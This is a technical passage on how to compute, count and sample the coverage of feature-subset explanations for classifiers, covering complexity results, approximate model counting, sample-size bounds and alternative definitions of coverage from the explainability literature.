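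This argument applies only when the radius grows with the number of features. At a fixed radius, listing the inputs takes polynomial time, although the table above shows that it is still impractical at radius 10.

Searching for a good explanation adds further difficulty. For models given as general circuits, Izza and colleagues cite a proof that finding small explanations with a required precision over the whole input space is complete for NP^PP, a class of problems that combine search with counting. They consider such problems almost certainly out of reach for current automated reasoning tools. But they show that for decision trees and the circuits above, it is possible to find in polynomial time an explanation from which no single feature can be dropped.

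Counting can be hard even when the model is simple. Barceló and colleagues prove that deciding whether any input within a given Hamming distance of x gets a different class is NP-complete for nearest-neighbour classifiers, including those with k = 1. N equals the size of the ball exactly when no such input exists, so an efficient method for computing N would also solve this NP-complete problem efficiently.

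The numerator can be easy to compute for the same classifiers. When k = 1, checking whether S is a sufficient reason takes polynomial time. If an input z fits S but gets the other class, its closest training example y has that class. Changing z to match y on every feature outside S keeps y the closest, because each change brings z one step closer to y and at most one step closer to any other example. So we only need to take each training example of the other class, give it the values of x on S, and classify the result. If none gets the other class, S is sufficient and the numerator is V(n − s, r), the number of inputs in the ball that fit S. The denominator may still be impractical to compute. For k = 3 and above, Barceló and colleagues show that even checking sufficiency is coNP-complete.

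For decision trees, by contrast, both counts are easy to compute, so a program can score any explanation of a prediction quickly. However, it may need a long search to find out whether a better explanation exists. With yes/no features, the shortest sufficient reason has the highest coverage, and *ExplAIner* includes a proof that checking whether a given sufficient reason is the shortest one is coNP-hard for trees.

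### Approximate model counting

When an exact count would take too long, an approximate model counter can estimate it. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. If the true count is c, the estimate lies between c/(1 + ε) and (1 + ε)c with probability at least 1 − δ. ApproxMC, a widely used counter, adds random conditions that each remove about half of the remaining solutions, until few enough are left to list. It then doubles the number left once for each condition added, and repeats the whole process to make a bad estimate unlikely.

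*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses this kind of counter to shorten sufficient reasons. It requires a minimum precision over the whole input space instead of a guarantee. The algorithm applies the deletion procedure to a sufficient reason. It tests each deletion by counting the inputs that match the remaining features and get the class of x. With m features, each count has a failure probability of δ/m, which keeps the chance of any failure below δ.

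They tested the counter on seven binarized neural networks, each trained to distinguish two handwritten digits. The weights and neuron outputs in such a network are all +1 or −1, so each neuron can be written as a condition that a weighted sum of yes/no variables reaches a threshold. The average explanation had 19 to 30 pixels, depending on the network, and shrank to between 9 and 13 with a required precision of 99 per cent. Finding a sufficient reason took about half a second, but shortening it took an average of 28 seconds on the fastest network and 345 on the slowest. On the slowest, 11 of 100 attempts failed to finish within the limits of two minutes per count and ten minutes per explanation. The paper does not state the number of neurons, so it is hard to predict how the method would scale. For random forests on datasets with 9 to 36 features, they estimated precision from random samples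 instead, which was usually much faster.

If most of that time was spent counting, each count took between 1.5 and 12 seconds. Coverage needs only two counts, so computing it may be practical for similar networks. However, counting N leaves every pixel free to change, whereas their algorithm always fixed some of them, and the distance limit makes the formula larger. Either difference could slow the counter down considerably.

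The error is also larger for coverage than for the precision figures of Izza and colleagues. They divide an approximate count by an exact one, because with n yes/no features, exactly 2^(n − s) inputs fit an explanation of s features. For an explanation that isn't sufficient, both counts in the coverage ratio are approximate. The two can each be off by a factor of 1 + ε in opposite directions, so the ratio can be off by a factor of (1 + ε)². With ε = 0.1, a true coverage of 70 per cent could come out anywhere between 58 and 85 per cent. If each count fails with probability at most δ, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 2δ.

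There are several ways to reduce this error:

- If S is sufficient within the ball, the numerator is V(n − s, r), and only the denominator needs an estimate. The possible range in the example narrows to between 64 and 77 per cent.
- If few inputs in the ball belong to other classes, it is better to count those and subtract them from V(n,r). When they make up 5 per cent of the ball, a 10 per cent error in their number changes N by only about half a per cent.
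- Otherwise, one can count the same-class neighbours that fit S and those that don't, and divide the first count by the sum of the two. With ε = 0.1, a true coverage of 70 per cent then comes out between 66 and 74 per cent. The result also can't exceed 100 per cent, which it can when the two parts of the ratio come from separate estimates.

### Questions that don't require counting

Part of a coverage profile requires only a search. For example, finding the nearest class change gives the coverage at all smaller radii, because coverage equals its baseline there. Barceló and colleagues give an example with a nearest-neighbour classifier (k = 1) for images of the digits 4 and 9. The nearest image that changes the prediction for one handwritten 4 differs from it in 13 of 784 pixels. At every radius up to 12, an explanation's coverage therefore depends only on its length. Finding this out by listing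 the ball of radius 13 would have meant classifying about 6 × 10^27 images. In their experiments, solvers found explanations for datasets with hundreds of features in under two minutes.

*ExplAIner* presents a query language in which users can state such searches without writing a new algorithm for each one. The language can test whether y is at least as close to x as z is in Hamming distance, by comparing how many feature values each shares with x. One query finds the nearest input with a different class, and another finds the farthest input with the same class. In the five-feature example, these are at distances 2 and 3 from 11111. Coverage stays constant from radius 3 onwards, because larger balls add no more same-class inputs. Counting therefore adds information only at radii 2 and 3.

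The same condition can describe a ball of radius r around x if the user supplies another input w at distance r from x. The ball contains the inputs at least as close to x as w. A query can then check whether S guarantees the prediction everywhere in the ball, which is the test for a distance-restricted explanation. For decision trees and d-DNNF circuits, a program can answer any fixed query of this kind with a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, which determines whether a formula has a solution.

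The language has no operator for counting inputs, so it cannot return coverage. For trees and d-DNNF circuits with yes/no features, the polynomials above would give the counts in polynomial time. For forests and neural networks, an exact count may be infeasible even when a solver can find the nearest input with a different class, and sampling is then the usual fallback.

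## Estimating coverage by sampling

When a ball has too many inputs to list, a program can estimate coverage from a random sample of them. The program needs only the model's predictions on inputs it chooses, so the method works for forests, neural networks and models whose internals are secret. This is consistent with the hardness results in the previous section. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) explains, for a similar problem, that computing a probability to very high precision is hard, but getting a rougher estimate is simple.

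With yes/no features, the procedure for an explanation S and a radius r is:

1. Draw a distance i between 0 and r, with probability C(n,i)/V(n,r).
2. Pick i of the n features at random and flip them in x to get a neighbour z.
3. Run the model on z, and discard z if it gets a different class from x.
4. Count z as a hit if none of the flipped features is in S.
5. Repeat until the sample contains m same-class neighbours. The estimate is the number of hits divided by m.

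The first two steps give every input in the ball the same chance of being drawn, so the neighbours kept in step 3 are a uniform sample of the same-class neighbours. If some combinations of values are impossible, step 3 can discard those too. With exponential weights instead of a ball, each feature changes independently, so there is no need to draw a distance.

Drawing inputs from the whole input space and keeping those in the ball is also correct, but rarely practical. With ten yes/no features, 17 per cent of all inputs lie within radius 3. With 100 features, the share within radius 5 is about 6 × 10^−23. Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues criticize LIME on similar grounds in *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* (2022). LIME changes each feature independently, so almost all its samples are far from x in Hamming distance, and filtering out the distant ones leaves too few.

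### Features with different numbers of values

If every feature has q values, step 1 uses the shell sizes C(n,i)(q − 1)^i, and step 2 replaces each chosen feature's value with one of the q − 1 others at random. If the features have different numbers of values, choosing features with equal probability in step 2 biases the sample, because changing a feature with many values can produce more inputs than changing a yes/no feature.

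A short dynamic programme fixes this. Let a_j be the number of other values that feature j can take, and let W(j,k) be the number of ways to change exactly k of the first j features. Then

W(j,k) = W(j − 1,k) + a_j W(j − 1,k − 1)

The first term counts the ways that leave feature j alone, and the second counts those that change it. The starting values are W(0,0) = 1 and W(0,k) = 0 for any other k. Once the table is complete, W(n,i) is the size of shell i, so step 1 draws distance i with probability proportional to W(n,i). Step 2 then goes through the features from the last to the first. If k changes are still to be made when it reaches feature j, it changes that feature with probability

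a_j W(j − 1,k − 1) / W(j,k)

and picks one of the a_j other values at random. The table has only about n × r entries.

In the example of the lender with ten regions, the shells at distances 0, 1 and 2 from the applicant who meets all three conditions contain 1, 11 and 19 inputs. The region has changed in 18 of the 19 inputs at distance 2, but choosing two of the three features uniformly at random would change it only two thirds of the time. With this error in step 2, even a very large sample would put the coverage of "stable income and low debt" at 25 per cent instead of 77.

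### Weighting the shells

Drawing the distance evenly from 0 to r in step 1 gives far too much weight to the small shells near x, where most explanations fit well. Suppose a model has ten yes/no features, the explanation names three of them, the radius is 3, and every input in the ball has the same class. The explanation fits 100, 70, 47 and 29 per cent of the inputs at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3. Even sampling would estimate the plain average of these figures, 61 per cent, but the true coverage is 64/176, or 36 per cent. Leaving out distance 0 lowers the estimate only to 49 per cent.

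Sampling from the ball in the correct proportions estimates overall coverage correctly but provides hardly any information about the closest inputs. A ball of radius 5 over 100 yes/no features is one example.

| Distance from x | Inputs | Share of the ball | Expected number in 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 5,051 | 0.006% | 0.06 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 0.2% | 2 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 4.9% | 49 |
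| 5 | 75,287,520 | 94.8% | 948 |

Most samples of 1,000 inputs would contain none within two changes of x, although those are the inputs a loan officer would probably call similar to x.

The remedy is to sample each shell separately and then combine the results. For shell i, let A_i be its size, p_i the share of sampled inputs with the class of x, and h_i the share that also fit S. The estimate for the whole ball is

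coverage ≈ Σ A_i h_i / Σ A_i p_i

The numerators and denominators need to be added up separately across shells, because averaging the shell coverages in proportion to shell size gives the wrong answer when the share of same-class inputs differs between shells. In the five-feature example at radius 2, {3,4,5} covers 100, 40 and 25 per cent of the same-class inputs at distances 0, 1 and 2. Weighting these by the shell sizes 1, 5 and 10 gives 34 per cent, but the true coverage is 40 per cent.

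The same shell samples give the coverage at every radius up to r, and so the whole coverage profile. Small shells don't need sampling. With 100 features, a program can list the 5,051 inputs within distance 2 and sample only the shells beyond.

### How many samples to draw

Each same-class neighbour in the sample is either a hit or a miss, and the chance of a hit is the true coverage. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed share of hits is likely to be from that chance:

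P(|estimate − coverage| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2ε²m)

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating coverage to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence takes m = 738 samples. Each sample must be a neighbour with the same class as x, so finding them takes more than 738 queries to the model. If a fifth of the neighbours share the class of x, it takes about 3,690 queries.

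| Maximum error (95% confidence) | Same-class samples | Queries if a fifth share the class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 185 | 925 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 3,690 |
| 0.02 | 4,612 | 23,060 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 92,225 |

Neither the number of features nor the radius appears in the formula. At a million predictions per second, 3,690 queries take about four milliseconds, even for a ball whose inputs would take millions of years to list. However, halving the error requires four times as many samples.

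Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, so it gives a larger sample size than necessary. Under the usual normal approximation, about 385 samples would be enough for a coverage near 50 per cent and about 140 for one near 90 per cent. Because the coverage is unknown in advance, it is reasonable to plan with Hoeffding's figure and then report a narrower confidence interval based on the observed hits.

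If a report contains several estimates, δ has to cover the chance that any of them is wrong. Using δ divided by the number of estimates for each one is enough. For 20 estimates that should all be within 0.05, this raises m from 738 to 1,337. The same sample can be used for all 20 if they concern explanations of the same input at the same radius.

Izza and colleagues compared sampling with an exact method on decision trees for eight datasets. They used both methods to search for short explanations with a precision of at least 90 per cent. The average lengths differed by at most 0.2 features and the average precisions by at most 0.7 percentage points, so sampling reduced quality very little. For neural networks, they preferred approximate model counting because its error is a percentage of the true value rather than a fixed amount.

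A fixed error is also a problem when an explanation has to reach a precision threshold, because no sample can reliably distinguish a precision of 95 per cent from one of 94.99 per cent. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* chooses the threshold at random from a narrow range around the one the user asked for, so a candidate's true precision is unlikely to be extremely close to the chosen threshold.

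### When coverage is small

An estimate with an error of 5 percentage points is acceptable when coverage is 70 per cent but useless when it is 2 per cent. For small coverages, the relative error matters, and it depends on the number of hits. A relative error of 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence requires roughly 380 hits. That means about 19,000 same-class samples at a coverage of 2 per cent and about 380,000 at 0.1 per cent.

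Even if a sample contains no hits, coverage is above zero, because x itself always fits. If the true coverage is c, the chance of no hits in m samples is (1 − c)^m. This is below 5 per cent once c exceeds about 3/m, so 3/m is an upper bound on coverage with 95 per cent confidence. After 738 samples without a hit, coverage is probably below about 0.4 per cent.

With yes/no features, it is usually better to estimate a small coverage indirectly. The section on the radius showed that coverage equals its baseline times local precision, divided by p, the share of the ball that has the class of x. The baseline needs no sampling. To estimate precision, a program flips only features outside S, so the explanation fits every input it queries. To estimate p, it samples from the whole ball and includes inputs of the other class in the total.

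Suppose a model has 100 yes/no features, a sufficient reason names 30 of them, and the radius is 10. The baseline is 2.4 per cent. If p, the share of the ball with the same class as x, is 60 per cent, coverage is 4.1 per cent. Since the reason is sufficient, only p needs to be estimated. If 738 queries put p between 55 and 65 per cent, coverage is between 3.7 and 4.4 per cent. Counting hits directly would take about 1,230 queries to collect 738 same-class neighbours, of which about 30 would fit the reason. Hoeffding's inequality would then show only that coverage is below about 9 per cent.

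The same approach works when features have different numbers of values. Running the dynamic programme without the features in S counts the inputs in the ball that fit the explanation. Dividing this count by the size of the ball gives the baseline.

### Comparing explanations on the same samples

Two explanations of the same input should be scored on the same sample of neighbours. Neighbours that fit both explanations or neither count equally towards the two coverage estimates, so the estimated difference in coverage is the share of the sample that fits only the first explanation minus the share that fits only the second.

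In the five-feature example at radius 2, {1} covers eight of the ten same-class neighbours and {1,2} covers seven of those eight, so they disagree on only one neighbour in ten. Measuring the difference in coverage equally well with separate samples takes about eight times as many samples as with a shared one, because the random errors in both estimates add up. The advantage of sharing is smaller when the explanations have no features in common. For {1} and {3}, separate samples would need about one and a half times as many. A shared sample is never worse for the same total number of samples, because separate samples divide that number between the two explanations.

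Suppose that, of 738 sampled neighbours, 40 fit only the first of two explanations and 20 fit only the second. If the two explanations had equal coverage, a split of these 60 neighbours at least this uneven would occur only about 1 per cent of the time. This is fairly convincing evidence that the first has higher coverage, although the estimated difference is less than three percentage points.

### Scoring on fresh samples

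An explanation should be scored on different samples from those the explainer used to find it. The explainer chose it from many candidates because it did well on those samples, and some of that success is luck. Suppose 20 explanations each have a true coverage of 50 per cent, and each coverage is estimated from 100 samples, with independent errors. The highest of the 20 estimates will be 59 per cent on average. Selection inflates precision estimates in the same way, so a method with a precision threshold, such as Anchors, tends to favour rules whose precision it has overestimated.

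The effect grows with the number of candidates. In *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, Koriche and colleagues use a solver to find the rule with at most k of d yes/no features that makes the fewest errors on a sample. They prove that the chosen rule's true error is within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the sample size is at least

(2/ε²)(k ln d + ln(2/δ))

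The datasets had 60 features on average. For explanations with up to five of 60 features and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 19,329 samples to choose an explanation well. By a similar calculation, reliably estimating the coverage of the explanation the solver chooses takes 4,833 same-class samples if the estimate reuses the samples it was chosen on, but only 738 if it uses fresh ones.

Explainers that fit a model to samples can also need more samples when the neighbourhood is small. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) gives two methods for fitting sparse linear functions, one exact and one faster. In the guarantee for the faster method, the sample size grows with cosh⁴(σ/2), where a larger σ makes the weights fall more quickly with distance from x. Going from σ = 1 to σ = 2 multiplies that factor by 3.5. The sample size in the exact method's guarantee doesn't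 depend on σ, and neither does the number of samples needed to estimate the coverage of an explanation that is already fixed.

### Why real records are not enough

A dataset usually contains too few people close to x to estimate coverage from real records instead of generated neighbours, whether or not unrealistic inputs should count. If 10,000 records were spread evenly over all combinations of 20 yes/no features, about two would lie within two changes of a given input. With 30 features, the expected number would be 0.004. Real records cluster, so the actual numbers are often higher, but they rarely reach the hundreds needed for an estimate, especially for an unusual applicant.

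Dasgupta and colleagues run into this problem when they estimate an explanation's faithfulness from test data. Their estimate is accurate given enough samples from the region where the explanation holds, and they say the difficulty is getting those samples. Shrotri and colleagues likewise warn that real data may be too sparse when users restrict attention to part of the input space.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, prove that the shortage can be severe. They consider an auditor who sees only a set of real inputs with the model's predictions and explanations, and wants to know how often those explanations misrepresent the model. The auditor needs an amount of data roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population in the smallest region that an explanation describes. In one of their examples, the data lie on three nested spheres, with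 the middle sphere in a different class from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation in a ball around it is either wrong for at least a sixth of the data in its region or describes at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is about one point in 1.2 billion.

Their setting has continuous features, but the same arithmetic applies to Hamming balls. If one record in 10,000 is a same-class neighbour of x, finding 738 of them takes about 7.4 million records. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users who pool their decisions and explanations can't verify the explanations in high-dimensional settings, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. An auditor can check coverage by querying the model on made-up inputs. An applicants' association that has only its members' decision letters could not check the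 lender's coverage figures, but a regulator with query access could.

### The stability rate of feature attributions

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use almost the same sampling procedure for a related measure, the stability rate. A feature attribution scores how much each feature contributes to a prediction, and they take the top quarter of the features as the explanation. They hide the other features, then reveal up to r of them at random. The stability rate is the probability that the prediction stays the same. In one example, the patches that LIME selected from a photograph were enough for the model to predict "loggerhead turtle", but revealing three more changed the prediction to "coral reef".

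If an explanation S contains s of n features, there are V(n − s, r) ways to reveal up to r others, which is also the number of inputs in a Hamming ball of radius r that fit S. The stability rate is the local precision of S when the explained input is the partly hidden image and each feature is either hidden or visible. It therefore measures whether S keeps the prediction stable, not how many same-class neighbours S covers.

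To draw a sample, Jin and colleagues first choose how many features to reveal, with probability proportional to the number of ways to reveal that many, and then choose which ones. They work with logarithms because these counts are too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. They use Hoeffding's inequality to set the sample size, which is 150 for each explanation and radius, given an error of 0.1 and 90 per cent confidence.

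They also prove a bound for samples in which the prediction never changes. If

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

and all m samples keep the prediction, then with confidence 1 − δ at most a share ε of all the possible additions would change it. For ε = δ = 0.05, this takes 59 samples instead of 738. The same test works for local precision in a Hamming ball. If 59 random inputs that fit S all get the class of x, precision is at least 95 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This doesn't prove that S is a sufficient reason, since the sample could easily miss a few exceptions.

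They tested the method on 2,000 images, each divided into 196 patches, and 10,653 short texts. On the image models, explanations from LIME and SHAP were more stable than those from gradient-based methods, and every method did better than choosing patches at random. On the text model, the methods were harder to tell apart. An earlier technique, MuS, gives guarantees that hold with certainty, but only for a smoothed version of the model that averages predictions with random features hidden. If that version keeps each feature with probability λ, the guarantees can't extend beyond 1/(2λ) added features, which is two at λ = 0.25. Sampling gave useful guarantees at much larger radii without changing the model, but they are statistical and don't protect against someone who searches for a harmful addition.

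At small radii, the outer shell also dominates the stability rate. If the explanation contains 49 patches and 147 are hidden, about 93 per cent of the possible additions at radius 10 reveal exactly ten patches. At radius 100, the typical addition reveals only 73 or 74, because there are far more ways to choose about half of the hidden patches than to choose 100 of them. Jin and colleagues mention two alternatives that would avoid this: a separate rate for each exact number of added features, and the lowest of those rates. The first corresponds to sampling each shell separately.

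### Sampling under constraints

Discarding impossible inputs is easy when they are a small part of the ball, but if only one input in a million obeys all the rules, almost every draw is wasted. CLIME, a tool introduced by Shrotri and colleagues in 2022, addresses this problem. The user writes the rules as a logical formula, and a specialized program draws directly from its solutions. One such program gives every solution exactly the same probability. Another is faster on large formulas but allows each probability to be off by a factor of up to 1 + ε.

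CLIME fits a linear model to the samples, as LIME does, and estimates the model's fidelity with a guaranteed relative error. Since this takes many samples when the true fidelity is low, CLIME first checks whether it is above a threshold the user chooses. With a tolerance of 0.1, 95 per cent confidence and a threshold of 0.1, the check takes 183 samples. If the fidelity appears to be below the threshold, CLIME stops. Otherwise, it draws as many samples as the guarantee requires.

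On 150 formulas for Anchors explanations of binarized neural networks, sampling was on average 7.5 times faster than approximate model counting, with the same guarantees. Sampling also doesn't require the network to be written as a formula.

The method can estimate the average of any yes/no quantity, so it could also estimate coverage. The formula would require an input to obey the rules and differ from x on at most r features. The program would then discard inputs of the other class and count hits as before. With the less exact sampler, the ratio of hits to misses could be off by a factor of up to (1 + ε)², because the sampler could draw hits slightly too often and misses slightly too rarely.

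In one experiment, sampling only nearby inputs exposed a model designed to mislead explanation methods. The model based its decisions on race for inputs that looked like real data and on an irrelevant feature for all others. LIME's samples were mostly unrealistic, so all 200 of its explanations ranked the irrelevant feature as most important. Shrotri and colleagues then used CLIME to sample only inputs within a chosen Hamming distance of each of the explained input's three nearest neighbours. On data about reoffending, race was the top feature in 60 per cent of explanations at distance 2, but the irrelevant feature was top in almost all of them from distance 5 onwards. For a model not designed to mislead, the top features hardly changed with distance.

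Sampling each shell separately should show the same switch in coverage. Close to x, nearly all same-class neighbours would share the applicant's race, and farther away they would share the irrelevant feature. A single estimate for a ball of radius 5 would rely mostly on samples from the outer shell and could miss the role of race entirely.

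## Other measures that are called coverage

In the five-feature example, an input is in class 1 if features 1 and 2 are both 1, or if features 3, 4 and 5 are all 1. The reason {1,2} for 11111 has a neighbourhood coverage of 70 per cent at radius 2. Other published definitions give the same reason a coverage of 25 or 44 per cent, and one gives no number. The definitions count different inputs, and coverage figures are comparable only if they are computed over the same inputs.

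### The probability that a rule applies

The best-known definition comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*. An anchor A is an if-then rule that x satisfies, and D is a "perturbation distribution", which generates variations of x. The coverage of A is

cov(A) = P(z satisfies A), with z drawn from D

This definition does not use the predicted class. The class matters only for precision, which is the probability that z has the same class as x given that z satisfies A.

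If D is uniform over all 32 inputs in the example, {1,2} has an Anchors coverage of 8/32, or 25 per cent. If D is uniform over the ball of radius 2, the coverage is 7/16, or 44 per cent, which is the constant-class baseline from the section on the radius. With yes/no features and either of these distributions, explanations of equal length always have the same Anchors coverage. In the ball, {1} and {3} both have a coverage of 11/16, although their neighbourhood coverages are 80 and 70 per cent.

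Anchors coverage is the probability that a user can apply the rule to the next input before knowing its class. In Ana's case, it is the probability that her loan officer can work out the model's decision on a new file from her explanation. Neighbourhood coverage concerns only applicants whom the model approves.

Anchors coverage and neighbourhood coverage can differ sharply near a decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a man whose income the model predicts to be above $50,000 with a probability of only 0.57. Almost any change to his data reverses the prediction, so his anchor needs nine conditions, including his race, occupation and age group. They consider such narrow anchors a limitation of their method. Neighbourhood coverage may not show how narrow an explanation is. Suppose a model puts only 11111 in class 1. The only sufficient reason for that prediction includes all five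 features, and its Anchors coverage is 1/32, or about 3 per cent. Its neighbourhood coverage is 100 per cent at every radius, because no other input is in the class. Very high neighbourhood coverage can therefore mean that x has hardly any same-class neighbours, which is a good reason to report the number of those neighbours as well.

D depends on the type of data. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues draw rows from a validation dataset, so coverage is the share of those rows that satisfy the rule. To estimate precision, they keep the rule's conditions fixed and take the rest of each row from the dataset. These rows can combine values that never occur together, so precision and coverage may be measured on different populations.

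Lopardo and colleagues define coverage as the share of documents in a collection that contain the rule's words. In their example, the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine" explain why a model rates a restaurant review as positive, with a precision of 97 per cent and a coverage of 12 per cent. Precision is measured on copies of that one review with other words replaced, but coverage is measured on real reviews, so the model may not rate 97 per cent of the real reviews containing those four words as positive.

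The standard software for text looks for the shortest rule with a precision of at least 95 per cent, rather than the rule with the highest coverage, because coverage can take a lot of computation and users often have no collection of documents. On the perturbed copies, the shortest rule also has the highest coverage, because each word is kept with probability one half and a rule of s words therefore applies to a fraction 2^−s of the copies. In a real collection, a longer rule may have higher coverage, since "not" and "bad" may well appear together more often than "scrumptious" appears.

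In a user study, Ribeiro and colleagues also measure "perceived coverage", the share of cases in which participants predicted the model's output instead of answering "I don't know".

### The share of recorded cases

Dataset coverage is the share of recorded cases that a rule applies to, as in Anchors for tabular data. Rocha Filho and colleagues report it alongside their score on perturbed copies.

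*Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva, 2026) includes a small sample that shows what difference the class makes. It has nine records with five yes/no features, A to E. The model puts three of the records in class 1, including 11111, the input to explain. The table gives scores for some rules that require the listed features to be 1. Anchors returned the second rule in the paper's test. The third is a shortest rule that makes no errors on the sample, and the fourth comes from a faster method that doesn't guarantee the shortest rule.

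| Rule | All records fitted | Class 1 records fitted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/9 | 3/3 | 3/7 |
| A, B, E | 3/9 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| A, C, D | 2/9 | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| A, B, C, E | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1/1 |

The Anchors rule has higher dataset coverage than the rule below it only because it also fits a record of the wrong class; the two rules have equal coverage of class 1 records. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues don't use Anchors' own precision and coverage in their comparisons, because Anchors generates new samples as it runs, whereas standard measures for rules assume a fixed dataset.

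They also use "coverage" for a score given to a single feature. This "feature coverage" is the number of other-class records in which the feature's value differs from its value in x, plus the share of same-class records in which the value is the same as in x. In the sample, E scores highest, with 3 + 1 = 4, and C lowest, with 1 + 2/3. Their algorithm uses these scores to decide which features to try first. The scores don't measure how general the finished explanation is.

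Dataset coverage can show how many actual people a rule applies to. Neighbourhood coverage can't, because it gives a common combination of facts the same weight as a rare one. But dataset coverage changes with the population. Dasgupta and colleagues make this point about faithfulness with the example of an animal recognizer, whose explanations might reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. A bank that opens a branch in a different region would have to recalculate its dataset coverage, even if the model stayed the same.

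### Coverage as set inclusion

Cooper and Amgoud compare coverages by set inclusion. In their terms, one explanation "subsumes" another if it fits every valid input that the other fits, and a coverage-based explanation is a sufficient reason that no other sufficient reason strictly subsumes. In their example from earlier, only women can be pregnant, so "is a woman" subsumes "is pregnant", and only "is a woman" qualifies as a coverage-based explanation. Likewise, under the bank's rule for premium accounts, "stable income and low debt" subsumes "premium account".

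When one sufficient reason subsumes another, every valid input that fits the narrower reason also fits the broader one. The broader reason therefore has at least as high a coverage in every ball, whatever the radius, distance or weights. If neither reason subsumes the other, their ranking by neighbourhood coverage may depend on the radius.

However, inclusion often leaves explanations unranked. In the five-feature example, {1,2} fits 11000 but not 00111, and {3,4,5} fits 00111 but not 11000. Neither subsumes the other, although their neighbourhood coverages at radius 2 are 70 and 40 per cent. Cooper and Amgoud show that without constraints, the minimal coverage-based explanations are exactly the ordinary minimal sufficient reasons. Inclusion is useful mainly when features depend on each other.

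Constraints can also make different explanations equally general. Suppose features 1 and 2 are both 1 exactly when feature 3 is 1. Then the explanations {1,2}, {3} and {1,2,3} apply to the same valid inputs. Cooper and Amgoud define a minimal version of their explanations, which excludes {1,2,3}. They also define a "preferred" version, which keeps only one of the other two.

Coverage-based explanations are harder to compute than ordinary sufficient reasons. Testing whether a set of feature values is sufficient is coNP-complete, while testing whether a sufficient reason is also coverage-based is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which researchers believe is harder. The second test requires showing, roughly, that for every rival explanation, some input rules it out. The algorithm for finding a coverage-based explanation starts with any sufficient reason and replaces it with a strictly more general one until none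 exists. This takes at most as many tests as there are features.

Considering only a sample of m inputs makes the problem much easier. With n features, finding a coverage-based explanation then takes time proportional to at most m²n², and the model can be a black box. But the explanation may be wrong outside the sample. Cooper and Amgoud use a model with four features that outputs 1 if features 1 and 2 are both 1 or if features 3 and 4 are both 1. In their sample of six inputs, feature 2 is 1 whenever feature 1 is, so feature 1 alone appears to be a sufficient reason for an output of 1, but the model outputs 0 for the input 1000.

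Explanations from a sample can also contradict each other. Suppose a model classifies a mouse as a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and an eagle as a non-mammal because it lays eggs. A platypus does both, but if the sample contains no such animal, both explanations can hold for every animal in it. Sufficient reasons for different classes can't conflict in this way if they hold for all valid inputs.

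PyXAI, a software library for explaining models, can compute coverage-based explanations for random forests. PyXAI's *Coverage Reasons* gives the example of an applicant who earns $33,000 and has a permanent position. Any one of three conditions is enough for the prediction: an income above $20,000, an income above $30,000, or a permanent position. The software never returns the $30,000 condition, because everyone who meets it also meets the $20,000 condition. The other two both qualify, and which one the software returns depends on the order in which it processes the features.

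A coverage-based explanation can be long, because the definition does not require it to be minimal. In a second example, PyXAI explains a credit decision made by a forest of 100 trees, which test 1,473 different conditions. The explanation contains 473 of these conditions. The software condenses them into nine statements, each giving a value or range for one of the 14 original features.

### The size of the region where an explanation holds

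Some measures describe how far an explanation can extend around x before it fails. Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Regional Descriptors*, look for the largest box around x in which the prediction stays the same or close enough. The box allows a range of values for each numerical feature and a set of values for each categorical feature. Its coverage is the probability that an input falls inside it. They estimate this probability from data.

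In one example, a 22-year-old woman asks for a loan of €4,000 to buy a car. The bank rejects her because the model rates the loan as a moderate risk. The box allows either sex, any level of savings and any purpose for the loan, but only ages from 19 to 22 and amounts from €4,000 to €5,389. The bank can therefore tell her that the rating would be the same even if she had large savings. If only her age changed, the rating would be the same at any age from 19 to 75. The box's age range is much narrower because the rating has to stay the same for every combination of the allowed values.

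With yes/no features, a box can only fix a feature or leave it free, so it is a feature-subset explanation. In the five-feature example, the largest box around 11111 that contains only class 1 inputs is the box for {1,2}, which contains 8 of the 32 inputs. Dandl and colleagues call a box "maximal" if extending it along any one feature would add an input with a different prediction. The box for {3,4,5} is also maximal, although it is only half as large.

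In *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024) use boxes for explanations that are simple approximations of the model, such as those LIME produces. They look for a large box in which the approximation's output is close to the model's almost everywhere, for example over at least 99 per cent of the volume, with 99 per cent confidence. They compare boxes by volume, so the comparison doesn't depend on how common the inputs are, and changing a feature's units doesn't change which box is larger.

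Finding the largest box can be impractical even with a moderate number of features. Havasi and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the number of model evaluations grows at least as fast as the number of ways to choose half of the features. There are 184,756 such choices for 20 features and about 155 million for 30. Their algorithm approximates the largest box. It first finds a safe range for each feature separately, then combines the ranges, shrinking them where necessary.

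In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) look for the widest cube centred on x in which an explanation's fidelity never falls below a chosen threshold. Their algorithm queries the model at random points in a cube, then tries a wider cube if fidelity meets the threshold at every point and a narrower one if it doesn't. If the explanation is a constant function, the task becomes the usual robustness test of finding the nearest input for which the model's prediction differs.

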